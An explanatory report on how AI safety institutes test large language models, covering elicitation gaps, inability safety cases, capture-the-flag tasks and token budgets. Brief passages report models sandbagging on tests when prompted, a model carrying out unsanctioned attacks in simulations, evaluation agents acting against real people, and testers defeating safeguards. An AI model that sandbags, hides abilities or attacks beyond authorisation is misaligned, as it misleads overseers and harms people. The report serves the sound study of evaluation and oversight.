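# Why large language models are hard for safety institutes to test: elicitation, coverage and access

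## What safety institutes test, and what a test result claims

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or acting for long stretches without supervision. Nearly all of these models are large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text. The United Kingdom founded the first institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States set up its own that same November. In June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Commerce Department turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 12 October 2026, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move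 to White House*, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier tests carry the name CAISI. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea also belong to the network of institutes that AISI (2026) describes.

Most safety institutes advise but do not license models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system "safe", and will not take responsibility for release decisions. An institute produces findings about a model, which companies and ministers may use or ignore. How much they can conclude from a finding depends on how the testers got it.

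### One task, from prompt to score

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In cyber security, the standard form is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF. The designer hides a "flag", usually a random string of characters, inside a computer system, and anyone who retrieves it has shown the skills needed to reach it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, note two advantages of the format. Designers can set a CTF at almost any level of difficulty, and a program can grade it at once, since the flag is either captured or not.

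In a hypothetical but typical task, the flag is in a file on a small web server whose login page has a flaw that lets a visitor insert commands. In the prompt, the testers give the model the server's address and the flag's format, and tell it to find the flag. A language model on its own only writes text, so the testers place it in a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands on a sealed-off machine and returns the output as text for the model to read. The model scans the server, reads the result, fetches the login page, tries an input, gets an error message, and tries another. A model working in a loop like this is called an agent.

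Testers set a budget that limits how long the loop can run. It is usually a cap on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The cap is part of the result. When AISI estimated in February 2026 how fast the cyber abilities of leading models were growing, it attached the condition "given a 2.5M token limit" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Once the agent submits a string or runs out of tokens, the scorer grades the attempt. For a CTF, the scorer is a few lines of code that compare the string with the flag and give one for a match and zero for anything else.

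A model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat the task. For most of the results in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers ran each task ten times per model. Say our agent finds the flag in three runs out of ten. Whether 30% is alarming depends on the baseline, which is how well people or older models do on the same task. Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into tiers, from novices with no technical background up to well-resourced states. They rank "cybersecurity apprentices" above "technical non-experts", for example, and testers should know how each group would score with only internet search. If apprentices manage four runs in ten and non-experts almost none, a model at three in ten is close to lifting a non-expert into the next tier. But AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists choices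 that change the baseline, including how long the human subjects get, whether they may use the internet, and whether they have any reason to try hard.

The full result is that this model, in this scaffold and with this many tokens, solved this task three times in ten, compared with four times in ten for apprentices, and any broader claim is an inference.

### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. AISI has two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. A second language model grades the answers against an expert-written rubric. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, and leading models exceeded the biology score in 2024. Question sets cover many topics quickly, but they don't resemble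 how a person would use a model to do harm, and AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

Agent tasks include CTFs and, at the most complex end, cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack through many linked steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model themselves. Some work through the fixed steps of a criminal scenario, while others start from a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets them. This tests the model in depth, but the experts' time is expensive, and AISI says they usually try each scenario only once.

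Uplift studies come closest to answering the question governments care about, because they compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one AISI study, non-experts used leading models to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of a group with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. This result is about writing a feasible protocol, which is still some way short of producing the virus in a laboratory.

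No institute can run an uplift study on every danger in every new model. In 2024, AISI ran quick automated tests first and brought in experts where those tests gave surprising results. This is a sensible use of limited time, but if a quick test misses an ability, nobody runs the slower expert test. AISI listed this possibility among its open scientific questions.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

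A released chatbot may refuse a request to break into a server. If a scorer logs the refusal as a failed attempt, the model gets the same zero it would get for not knowing how. But the refusal comes from safeguards, the refusal training and filters that developers put between a released model and a harmful request. It doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, and a determined user may get round the safeguards. To measure capability, testers therefore want a "helpful-only" model, a version that its developer has not trained to refuse.

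Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked. AISI reported in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, when a prompt told them to. This showed a capability, but AISI had no evidence that any model sandbagged spontaneously, which would have shown a propensity. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is a finding about propensity because it concerns how often the model carried out attacks that the testers had not authorised.

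Testers measure safeguards by how much effort it takes to defeat them. AISI defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort required differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

Each property supports a different argument for releasing a model. Goemans and colleagues give three: the model could not do the harm even without safeguards (inability), it could not do the harm with the safeguards in place (control), or it could do the harm but reliably will not (trustworthiness). They regard inability as the simplest and best understood argument, and wrote in 2024 that developers were largely relying on it, explicitly or implicitly.

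### The inability argument and its six premises

The inability argument is that a model that fails the tests for a harmful capability does not have that capability. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduced the work of Goemans and colleagues in November 2024, says this argument is implicit whenever capability evaluations are used to show that a system is safe. The template makes the argument explicit as a safety case, a method borrowed from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to settle.

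The broad claim here is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so they rely on monitoring after release for novel attacks and use tests to support the claim only for conventional ones. They divide conventional attacks into threat models, which they call risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. Their example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. No one can safely stage that scenario, so they replace it with proxy tasks. One set of CTFs covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them, and each set has a score the model must stay below. The model's results on these tasks form the lowest level of the argument.

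To limit the work, developers using the template test at least the "easiest" threat models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot manage the simplest harmful acts is unlikely to manage harder ones. This rule works well for people but is less reliable for language models, whose abilities do not improve in the same order as a human trainee's. AISI's experience gives some reason for caution, since it found that scores can vary greatly between cyber domains, so a low score in one is weak evidence about the others.

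Every step down also rests on a side-claim, such as the claim that the list of threat models is adequate or that the CTFs resemble the real work. Goemans and colleagues pair the claims with "defeaters", reasons why they might be false. One is that states keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer cannot list them. Another is that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model is bad at. They leave some side-claims as assumptions, including the claim that they have identified every way testers could underestimate a model.

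When a government institute does the testing, the argument has six premises.

1. The testers drew out the model's full ability. The work of doing so, with better prompts, tools, scaffolds or extra training, is called elicitation. How much is enough depends on the attacker: matching what a novice would try is fairly easy, while a hostile state may have private data to train the model on that no tester has seen.
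2. The tasks covered the routes by which harm could come about.
3. The model behaved in the test as it would outside it. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought models of the day very unlikely to be capable of it. AISI's 2025 result with prompted models has made that harder to maintain.
4. The scores are right. A grader can mark a good answer wrong, a task can be broken in a way that makes it unsolvable, and the threshold itself can sit in the wrong place.
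5. The testers had the right model, with enough access and time. AISI asks developers for a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further. It has no legal power to insist. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount how in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and how access came back only after 17 days.
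6. The testers had the means to do the work safely. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, as it explained in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The template has claims to match the first four, but none for access to the model or for safe conditions, probably because Goemans and colleagues were writing for developers, who own the model and can test it for as long as they like. An outside tester faces all of the developer's uncertainties as well as those two. The uncertainties also interact. Agents in the August incident had internet access because a real attacker would have it, so tighter controls on that access make the test safer but quite possibly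 lower the measured ability.

### Why a pass needs less than a fail

A model passes a test when it does the dangerous thing, or a stand-in for it, so a pass is bad news. A pass is also much easier to interpret than a fail, as some notation shows. Let *e* be a way of running the model (a prompt, a scaffold, a budget, perhaps some further training), *t* a task that stands for some route to harm, *s(e, t)* the model's success rate, and *θ* the success rate that would cause concern. The claim that an attacker could use the model for harm means that *s(e, t)* ≥ *θ* for **some** *e* within the attacker's reach and **some** *t*. The claim that the attacker could not means that *s(e, t)* < *θ* for **every** such *e* and **every** *t*.

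One good example proves the first statement. The second covers a huge number of combinations, and the testers have tried only a few, so they need some reason to think the rest would have failed too. The first three premises are meant to supply that reason.

A pass does not depend on most of these assumptions. If the model found the flag with a clumsy prompt and a small budget, better elicitation would only strengthen the finding. Sandbagging is not a concern, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. Having only three days to test does not matter if the model passed in that time. But the score must be correct, since an agent may have found a copy of the answer instead of breaking in. The tested model must also be the one people are worried about, or close to it. A solved CTF is evidence that the model could help an attacker only if the task resembles a real step in an attack, which is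 a much weaker requirement than having a complete set of tasks.

A small number of test runs can also miss a capability. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who can make thirty attempts with that model has a 96% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent and there is no penalty for failure.

Goemans and colleagues admit that their claims are all or nothing and suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose a tester is 90% sure of each of the six premises and treats them as independent. The chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. This is the chance that the argument for calling the model harmless is sound. The chance that the model is harmless may be higher, because a model can be incapable even when the test of it was poor. In practice, the premises tend to hold or fail together rather than independently,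 because a tester short of time will probably elicit badly and skip tasks as well.

The inability argument is still useful when a model scores close to nothing on easy tasks, because the conclusion will hold even if the premises are all somewhat wrong. In August 2024 AISI held that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough. Three months later it added that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a modest shortfall in elicitation matters little for a model that scores 5% but a great deal for one that scores 45%. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low as one remedy. In cyber security, the strongest models have since moved a long way towards the threshold or past it. AISI's summary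 of its spring 2026 tests describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. The case for releasing such models has to rest mainly on safeguards, although AISI expects even those arguments to include some claim about inability.

### Whether a test can certify a model

In October 2024, AISI judged the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", by which it meant giving confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It also wrote that it had a long way to go on elicitation before it could claim to get anywhere near the most a motivated user could get from a model.

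There is no sign that AISI has changed its view. None of the posts on its blog up to 26 October 2026 announces a new one in its title or summary, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 acknowledges that AISI may generally underestimate the ceiling of models' capabilities. The closest AISI has come to a change is in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), which offers its help in developing practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but disclaims any wish to impose requirements on developers. Certification would need such standards first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want a British certification scheme, with AISI helping to set the requirements, but it would certify the firms that test models rather than the models.

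## The elicitation gap: how far a test can fall short of what a model can do

The first premise of the inability argument is that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Nobody draws out a model's full ability, so the premise only makes sense relative to what a particular attacker could draw out. The elicitation gap is the best result that attacker could get from the model, minus the result the testers got.

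In the notation of the previous section, let *e₀* be the way the testers ran the model and *E(a)* the set of all the ways of running it that are open to an actor *a*. On a task *t*, the gap is

*G(a, t)* = max { *s(e, t)* : *e* in *E(a)* } − *s(e₀, t)*

The testers have measured the second term. They have to estimate the first.

The agent found its flag in 30% of runs, but other people could get different results from the same model. In an invented example, a novice who pastes error messages into a chat window could reach 15% at best, a criminal group that pays two programmers to build a better scaffold could reach 50%, and a state that trains the model on its own records of past break-ins could reach 80%. Subtracting the test score gives gaps of −15, 20 and 50 points. If a success rate of 40% would cause concern, the test is correctly reassuring about the novice but falsely reassuring about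 the criminals and the state.

Negative gaps do seem to occur. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The novices averaged 0.253 on a molecular biology test, while a model alone scored 0.492 from a plain prompt with no worked examples. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the figures were 0.422 and 0.605. Only ten people took the written tests, and the models did not always score higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211, but a few of the novices had found some of the questions online.

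A study of novices measures the help they got from a model, which may be less than they could get with practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, leaves open both that benchmarks overstate how useful models are to untrained people and that the trial understates what more proficient novices would achieve.

### What testers can change, and what it costs

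Elicitation usually starts with the prompt. Testers can remove an ambiguity from the instructions, ask the model to split the task into parts, or add a few solved examples. The main expense is staff time, since someone has to read the failed attempts to see what went wrong. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a testing guide from the safety institutes' international network, NAAIMES, points out that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. Giving every model the same prompt therefore makes a comparison fairer but may measure some of the models poorly.

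Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high temperature it picks less likely ones more often, so its attempts vary more. Many recent models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. NAAIMES warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance by storing its parameters at lower precision. Each setting is easy to change, but testing every combination takes many runs. Four temperatures and three levels of effort, with ten runs per combination, require 120 runs of every task.

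Tools such as a web browser let the model do more, and the scaffold controls when it can use them, what it remembers, and what happens after an error. Both take engineering time, and a badly built tool can lower the score, but the gains can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it). After Google's Project Naptime put it in a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

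Testers can also run several copies of a model and have them criticise or debate each other's work. Each copy uses tokens, so this method suits testers and attackers who can pay for the computing.

Fine-tuning goes further by training the model on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. Testers need those examples, and they need either the model's weights or a developer who will run the training for them. Computing power is rarely the obstacle. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Data can be much harder to get. One method they reviewed relied on 800,000 human judgements of single steps in mathematical reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

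Scaffolds are getting easier to build because models can now write them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for a weaker one, on tasks about working out what other people believe. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's score by 0.423, to 0.912, close to the 0.939 of a scaffold based on human ideas about the problem. A novice with access to a strong model may therefore get a scaffold that once required a programmer, which would raise the novice's *E(a)* without the novice learning anything. How much of the gain belongs to the weaker model is debatable, since the stronger one worked out the structure of the problem beforehand and wrote it into the scaffold. This matters to a tester who has to say which of the two models is dangerous, though not to an attacker.

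### The five-to-twentyfold figure

AISI writes that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The range comes from Davidson and colleagues, who wanted a common unit for techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is *C′/C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the original model and *C′* is the estimated compute needed to train a model that scores as well without the technique as the original does with it.

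One study estimated how much extra training computation would match the gains from techniques such as scaffolding. The researchers ran no experiments, so they usually had to settle for a lower bound from published results. For example, GPT-3.5 running in LATS, a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming benchmark. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computation to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS also made about 80 calls to the model for every problem.

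| Technique | Benchmark | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times the running cost |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Many | More than 9 | 10 times the running cost |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Facts, arithmetic, dates | More than 20 | About 0.1% of training compute |
| Tree-searching agent (LATS) | Programming | More than 10 | About 80 times the running cost |
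| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times the running cost and about 0.05% of training compute |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and many had gains above 20, so 20 was not an upper limit. The individual numbers are also unreliable. For one combination of techniques in mathematics, the method gave an estimate of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues took estimates like this as a sign that their model of scaling had broken down. The gains are also narrow, since a model that has learned to use a calculator is no better at chemistry. They were measured on models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train models to reason step by step by default, so a tester today gets some of these gains without doing anything. The finding about price has held up best, because many people who could never train a leading model can still afford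 to improve one.

### The same model under weak and strong elicitation

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, on tasks like those the institutes use. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 36 CTFs from a competition for high-school students. In a standard scaffold with at most 20 rounds of action, the model solved 58% of them on a single attempt.

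Wei and colleagues then looked for the best result from each of five methods within eight hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres. One method gave the model more attempts, and another gave it more rounds within an attempt. In a third, the model read its failed attempt and rewrote the prompt before trying again. The researchers also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other tasks and, as a separate method, had it redesign its own scaffold. They allowed no outside hints and no stronger model, so that any gain would come from the model itself.

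Rewriting the prompt worked best. It raised performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 80%, for less than $36 of computing. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of strong elicitation, because the baseline is one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts worked. But rewriting also beat plain repetition, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. Training on the 33 successes also helped, even on tasks the model had not seen, although too much training made the model's attempts more alike and repeated attempts less useful.

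According to Wei and colleagues, when the UK and US institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they varied the number of attempts and rounds but did not use prompt rewriting, self-training or scaffold redesign. An attacker with an open-weight model could have used all three for very little money.

There is a gap of similar size in software engineering. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. It also cites a comparison of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models stable. If this holds for dangerous tasks, a weak test can still show which of two models is more capable, but it is much less useful for showing that a model is below a threshold,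 which the inability argument depends on.

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that the elicitation method affected results on some agent tasks far more than the model version did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites this result and concludes that a capability claim made without stating the elicitation method is only a claim about a test configuration.

### AISI's protocol

AISI has tried to make elicitation depend less on individual skill. Over two months, its Science of Evaluations team put together a protocol, a checklist for running elicitation as an experiment, for use across the institute's work on cyber security, autonomous systems and criminal misuse.

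Researchers start by setting a baseline, a plain way of running the model against which they can judge a new prompt or scaffold. Without it, they can't tell whether a score of 45% in an elaborate scaffold means the scaffold added 30 points or nothing. They choose a type of analysis and run a pilot, a small trial that can catch a broken tool or a misread instruction before the expensive runs begin. During the work they fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique they think might help. At the end they report all the results, including negative ones, in a common format.

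AISI's reason for reporting negative results is that other teams will otherwise repeat the same dead ends. These results also help readers judge whether a low score means the model can't do the task. If a model still scores 5% after twelve serious attempts to raise its score, that is better evidence of inability than a 5% score after one attempt, but readers can tell the difference only if the testers report the failed attempts.

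The protocol also matches elicitation to the type of attacker. Attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and how much computing they can pay for, and testers can limit themselves in the same ways. AISI suggested in 2024 that testers could simulate an inexperienced user by taking prompts from recorded conversations between such users and a model.

It is hard to know when to stop trying to improve a model's score. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would get the model through more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would bring. Wei and colleagues propose that evaluators should, at a minimum, keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. This would be better than a single pass rate, but a score that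 has levelled off in one scaffold may still jump in another.

### When tuning inflates the score

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is, if testers tune the prompt or scaffold on the same tasks they use for the final score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and the testers try 20 prompts that are in fact equally good. The 20 scores will vary by chance, and the best will be around 43% on average. Testers who report that score will overstate the model's ability by about 13 points without doing anything dishonest. The overstatement can be larger if they add a hint to the prompt that happens to fit those 40 tasks and no others.

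The remedy is the dev/test split, a standard practice in machine learning. Testers tune on one set of tasks, the development set, and take the final score from another that they have not touched. Wei and colleagues, for instance, set aside 54 tasks for development and kept 36 for the test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each. NAAIMES recommends dividing the tasks three ways:

- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand;
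- 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning;
- 20 to 30% for the final score.

No task may appear in more than one set, and testers should not look at the final set while they tune. NAAIMES calls failing to separate tuning data from reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

Splitting the tasks can leave few for the final test, because agent tasks are expensive to build and an institute may not have many. If it has only 40, the final set has 8 to 12. With ten tasks and one run of each, a measured success rate of 30% has a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. How much tuning inflates a score also varies. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, the scaffold-writing models scored only 0.021 higher on the 5% of tasks they could check against than on the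 full set.

A strict split between tuning and test tasks can also lead testers to underestimate some attackers. Someone trying to crack a stolen file can try as often as they like and use each failure to adjust the next attempt, so tuning on the target is part of the attack. Wei and colleagues therefore let the model rewrite its prompts on the test tasks themselves, working from its latest failed attempt and its earlier rewrites. They distinguish such cases from attacks on a system that keeps track of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords. There the attacker has to prepare on other material and may get only one chance, so a score from an untouched test set is closer to what they would achieve.

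### Why tests give only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argue that a capability test can show the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum. Their argument has four premises.

1. A pass proves an ability, while a fail covers only the way the testers ran the model.
2. Other ways of running the same model can turn failure into success. The jump from 5% to 71% on buffer overflows is their main example, and they add that scores on many benchmarks keep creeping up with no change to the model.
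3. Nobody has a principled method for telling whether elicitation has reached its limit.
4. A model can pick up skills from what it reads during a task. If it has some of the component skills of an attack, testers cannot easily predict whether it could acquire the missing ones in this way. Even a model that narrowly fails at every component might get there.

They conclude that a model's failure to show a capability in a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. They also hold that more thorough testing will not solve this problem as long as the tests rely on observing what models do.

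Hardly anyone would dispute the first two premises. The argument depends mostly on the claim that testers cannot know how good their elicitation was, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose testers start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and let *q* be the chance that their test would find the capability if it were there. If the test doesn't find it, the chance that the model has it anyway is (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*). This is about 9% when *q* is 0.9, which is fairly reassuring, but it is 33% when *q* is 0.5 and 44% when *q* is 0.2, hardly lower than the initial 50%. Barnett and Thiergart are in effect claiming that nobody has a sound way to estimate *q*.

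This argument seems right that testers can't be certain, but it seems to understate the evidence they can gather. They can learn something about *q* by recording how a score changes with effort and by checking how often later techniques overturned old results. Neither method rules out a better scaffold next year, but a government that has to decide this month can use a rough estimate. How far the model fell short also matters. If it scored near zero on easy tasks, the conclusion that it lacks the ability would probably hold even if elicitation was poor. The argument is strongest when a model fails narrowly or manages only some parts of a task.

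### Where the testers have the advantage

An institute worried about misuse needs to get at least as much out of a model as attackers would, so that *G(a, t)* is zero or less for every attacker who matters. It doesn't need to find the most the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle and describe how it could happen. Testers may have a helpful-only model, while attackers have to get past the released model's safeguards, and testers may be able to fine-tune a model that the public can only send messages to. AISI also asks developers for regular technical discussions during testing, partly to learn which elicitation techniques work on the new model, and outside attackers don't get those discussions.

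The reply is most convincing for novices using a model that stays on its developer's servers. Professional testers have better tools and more knowledge, and in Zhang and colleagues' results even a model given a plain prompt often outscored the novices. The reply is weaker for an organised criminal group, which may lack the helpful-only model but can keep working for months after release and copy scaffolds that others publish in the meantime. *E(a)* therefore keeps growing after the test. AISI acknowledged this in 2024, when it listed new agent frameworks and new elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again after release.

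Testers lose most of this advantage with open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them and train away their refusals. Testers may still be more skilled than most attackers, but they would have to be more skilled than all of them for as long as copies of the model exist. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights. An argument that a closed model is safe because only the testers could fine-tune it therefore rests on an unstated assumption that the developer can keep the weights secure. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

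Even when a state has not stolen the model, its skills are classified, so an institute cannot easily tell whether its own testers have matched them. Barnett and Thiergart offer some reassurance, arguing that a capable state may find it easier to carry out an attack with its own staff than to get a model no more skilled than they are to do it. But this stops being true once the model saves enough money or allows attacks on a scale that no staff could manage, and a model can do either without exceeding human ability.

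The reply does not work at all for a model that acts against its operators' wishes, because no human attacker's skill sets the standard, and the model may be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at drawing them out. Fine-tuning might force out an ability that a model is hiding, but only where people can supply examples of the right behaviour. They can do this for known kinds of software vulnerability, but not for a kind that no human has discovered.

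## How the computing budget changes the score

After choosing a prompt and a scaffold, testers still have to set the token cap, which limits test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Raising the cap is the simplest form of elicitation because it takes money but no skill, and an attacker can do the same.

A model's capability curve plots its success rate against the cap on its computing budget, with the prompt and scaffold held fixed. A score at a single cap is one point on that curve. The score is a fair summary of what the model can do in this setup if the curve is flat at that point, but only a lower bound if the curve is still rising.

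Testers can draw the whole curve from one batch of long runs. They note how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, and count the run as a success at every cap above that number and a failure at every cap below it. Suppose four runs out of five succeed, after 1, 4, 9 and 30 million tokens. The success rate is 20% at a cap of 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million. But METR points out in a July 2026 note that an agent that knows it has a small budget may plan differently, just as a person would with a day instead of a week. The curve may therefore be too low at small budgets, though METR is unsure how large the effect is.

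### One long run or many short ones

Testers can use a computing budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several independent runs. A long run gives the agent time to notice a mistake and try something else. Separate runs help when an early mistake would ruin the whole attempt, because each run starts afresh.

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task in one run, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 3% chance per run therefore has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in fifty runs. Testers who make only ten runs will usually miss this ability.

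This calculation describes a real threat only if the attacker can tell which run worked. A hacker knows at once whether a stolen password opens an account, so 49 failed runs use up little besides tokens, provided they don't set off an alarm. Someone with fifty laboratory protocols, of which one or two are sound, would have to test them in a laboratory to find out which. The 3% must also be the chance of success on that particular task. A model that averages 3% over a hundred tasks may solve three of them every time and never solve the rest, in which case it would still solve only 3% of the tasks with fifty runs at each.

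Grading mistakes add up in the same way. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of fifty failures. *The Capability Frontier*, a comparison of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, corrects for both the underestimate from a single run and the overestimate from taking the best of several noisy runs.

Parallel runs can't replace a long one if the task needs more tokens than each run has. If an agent needs 25 million tokens to complete an attack, ten runs of 2.5 million will all fail, even though they use the same total. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies fairly little on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on one task therefore rises steeply around a certain budget. The curve for a test suite looks smooth because this rise comes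 at different budgets for different tasks.

### What AISI found when it raised the cap

A low cap on an agent's computing budget used to have little effect on its score, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from errors, and extra tokens mostly led to more of the same. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this had changed by March 2026. AISI and the security company Irregular each gave older and newer models a selection of their private cyber tasks, with caps of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 rounds of action at Irregular. Both used software that let an agent keep track of its history once that history exceeded the amount of text the model can read at once. The newer models, from November 2025, made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times those of typical tests.

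In AISI's results, the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, and at that rate the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

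AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, also covers software, mathematics and medicine. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe most of the experiments in detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same simple scaffold. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on most benchmarks the run counted as solved if any answer was correct. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

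The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the one McFadyen and colleagues allowed. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they estimated the usual budgets because the public rankings limit time or rounds of action instead of tokens.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
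| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

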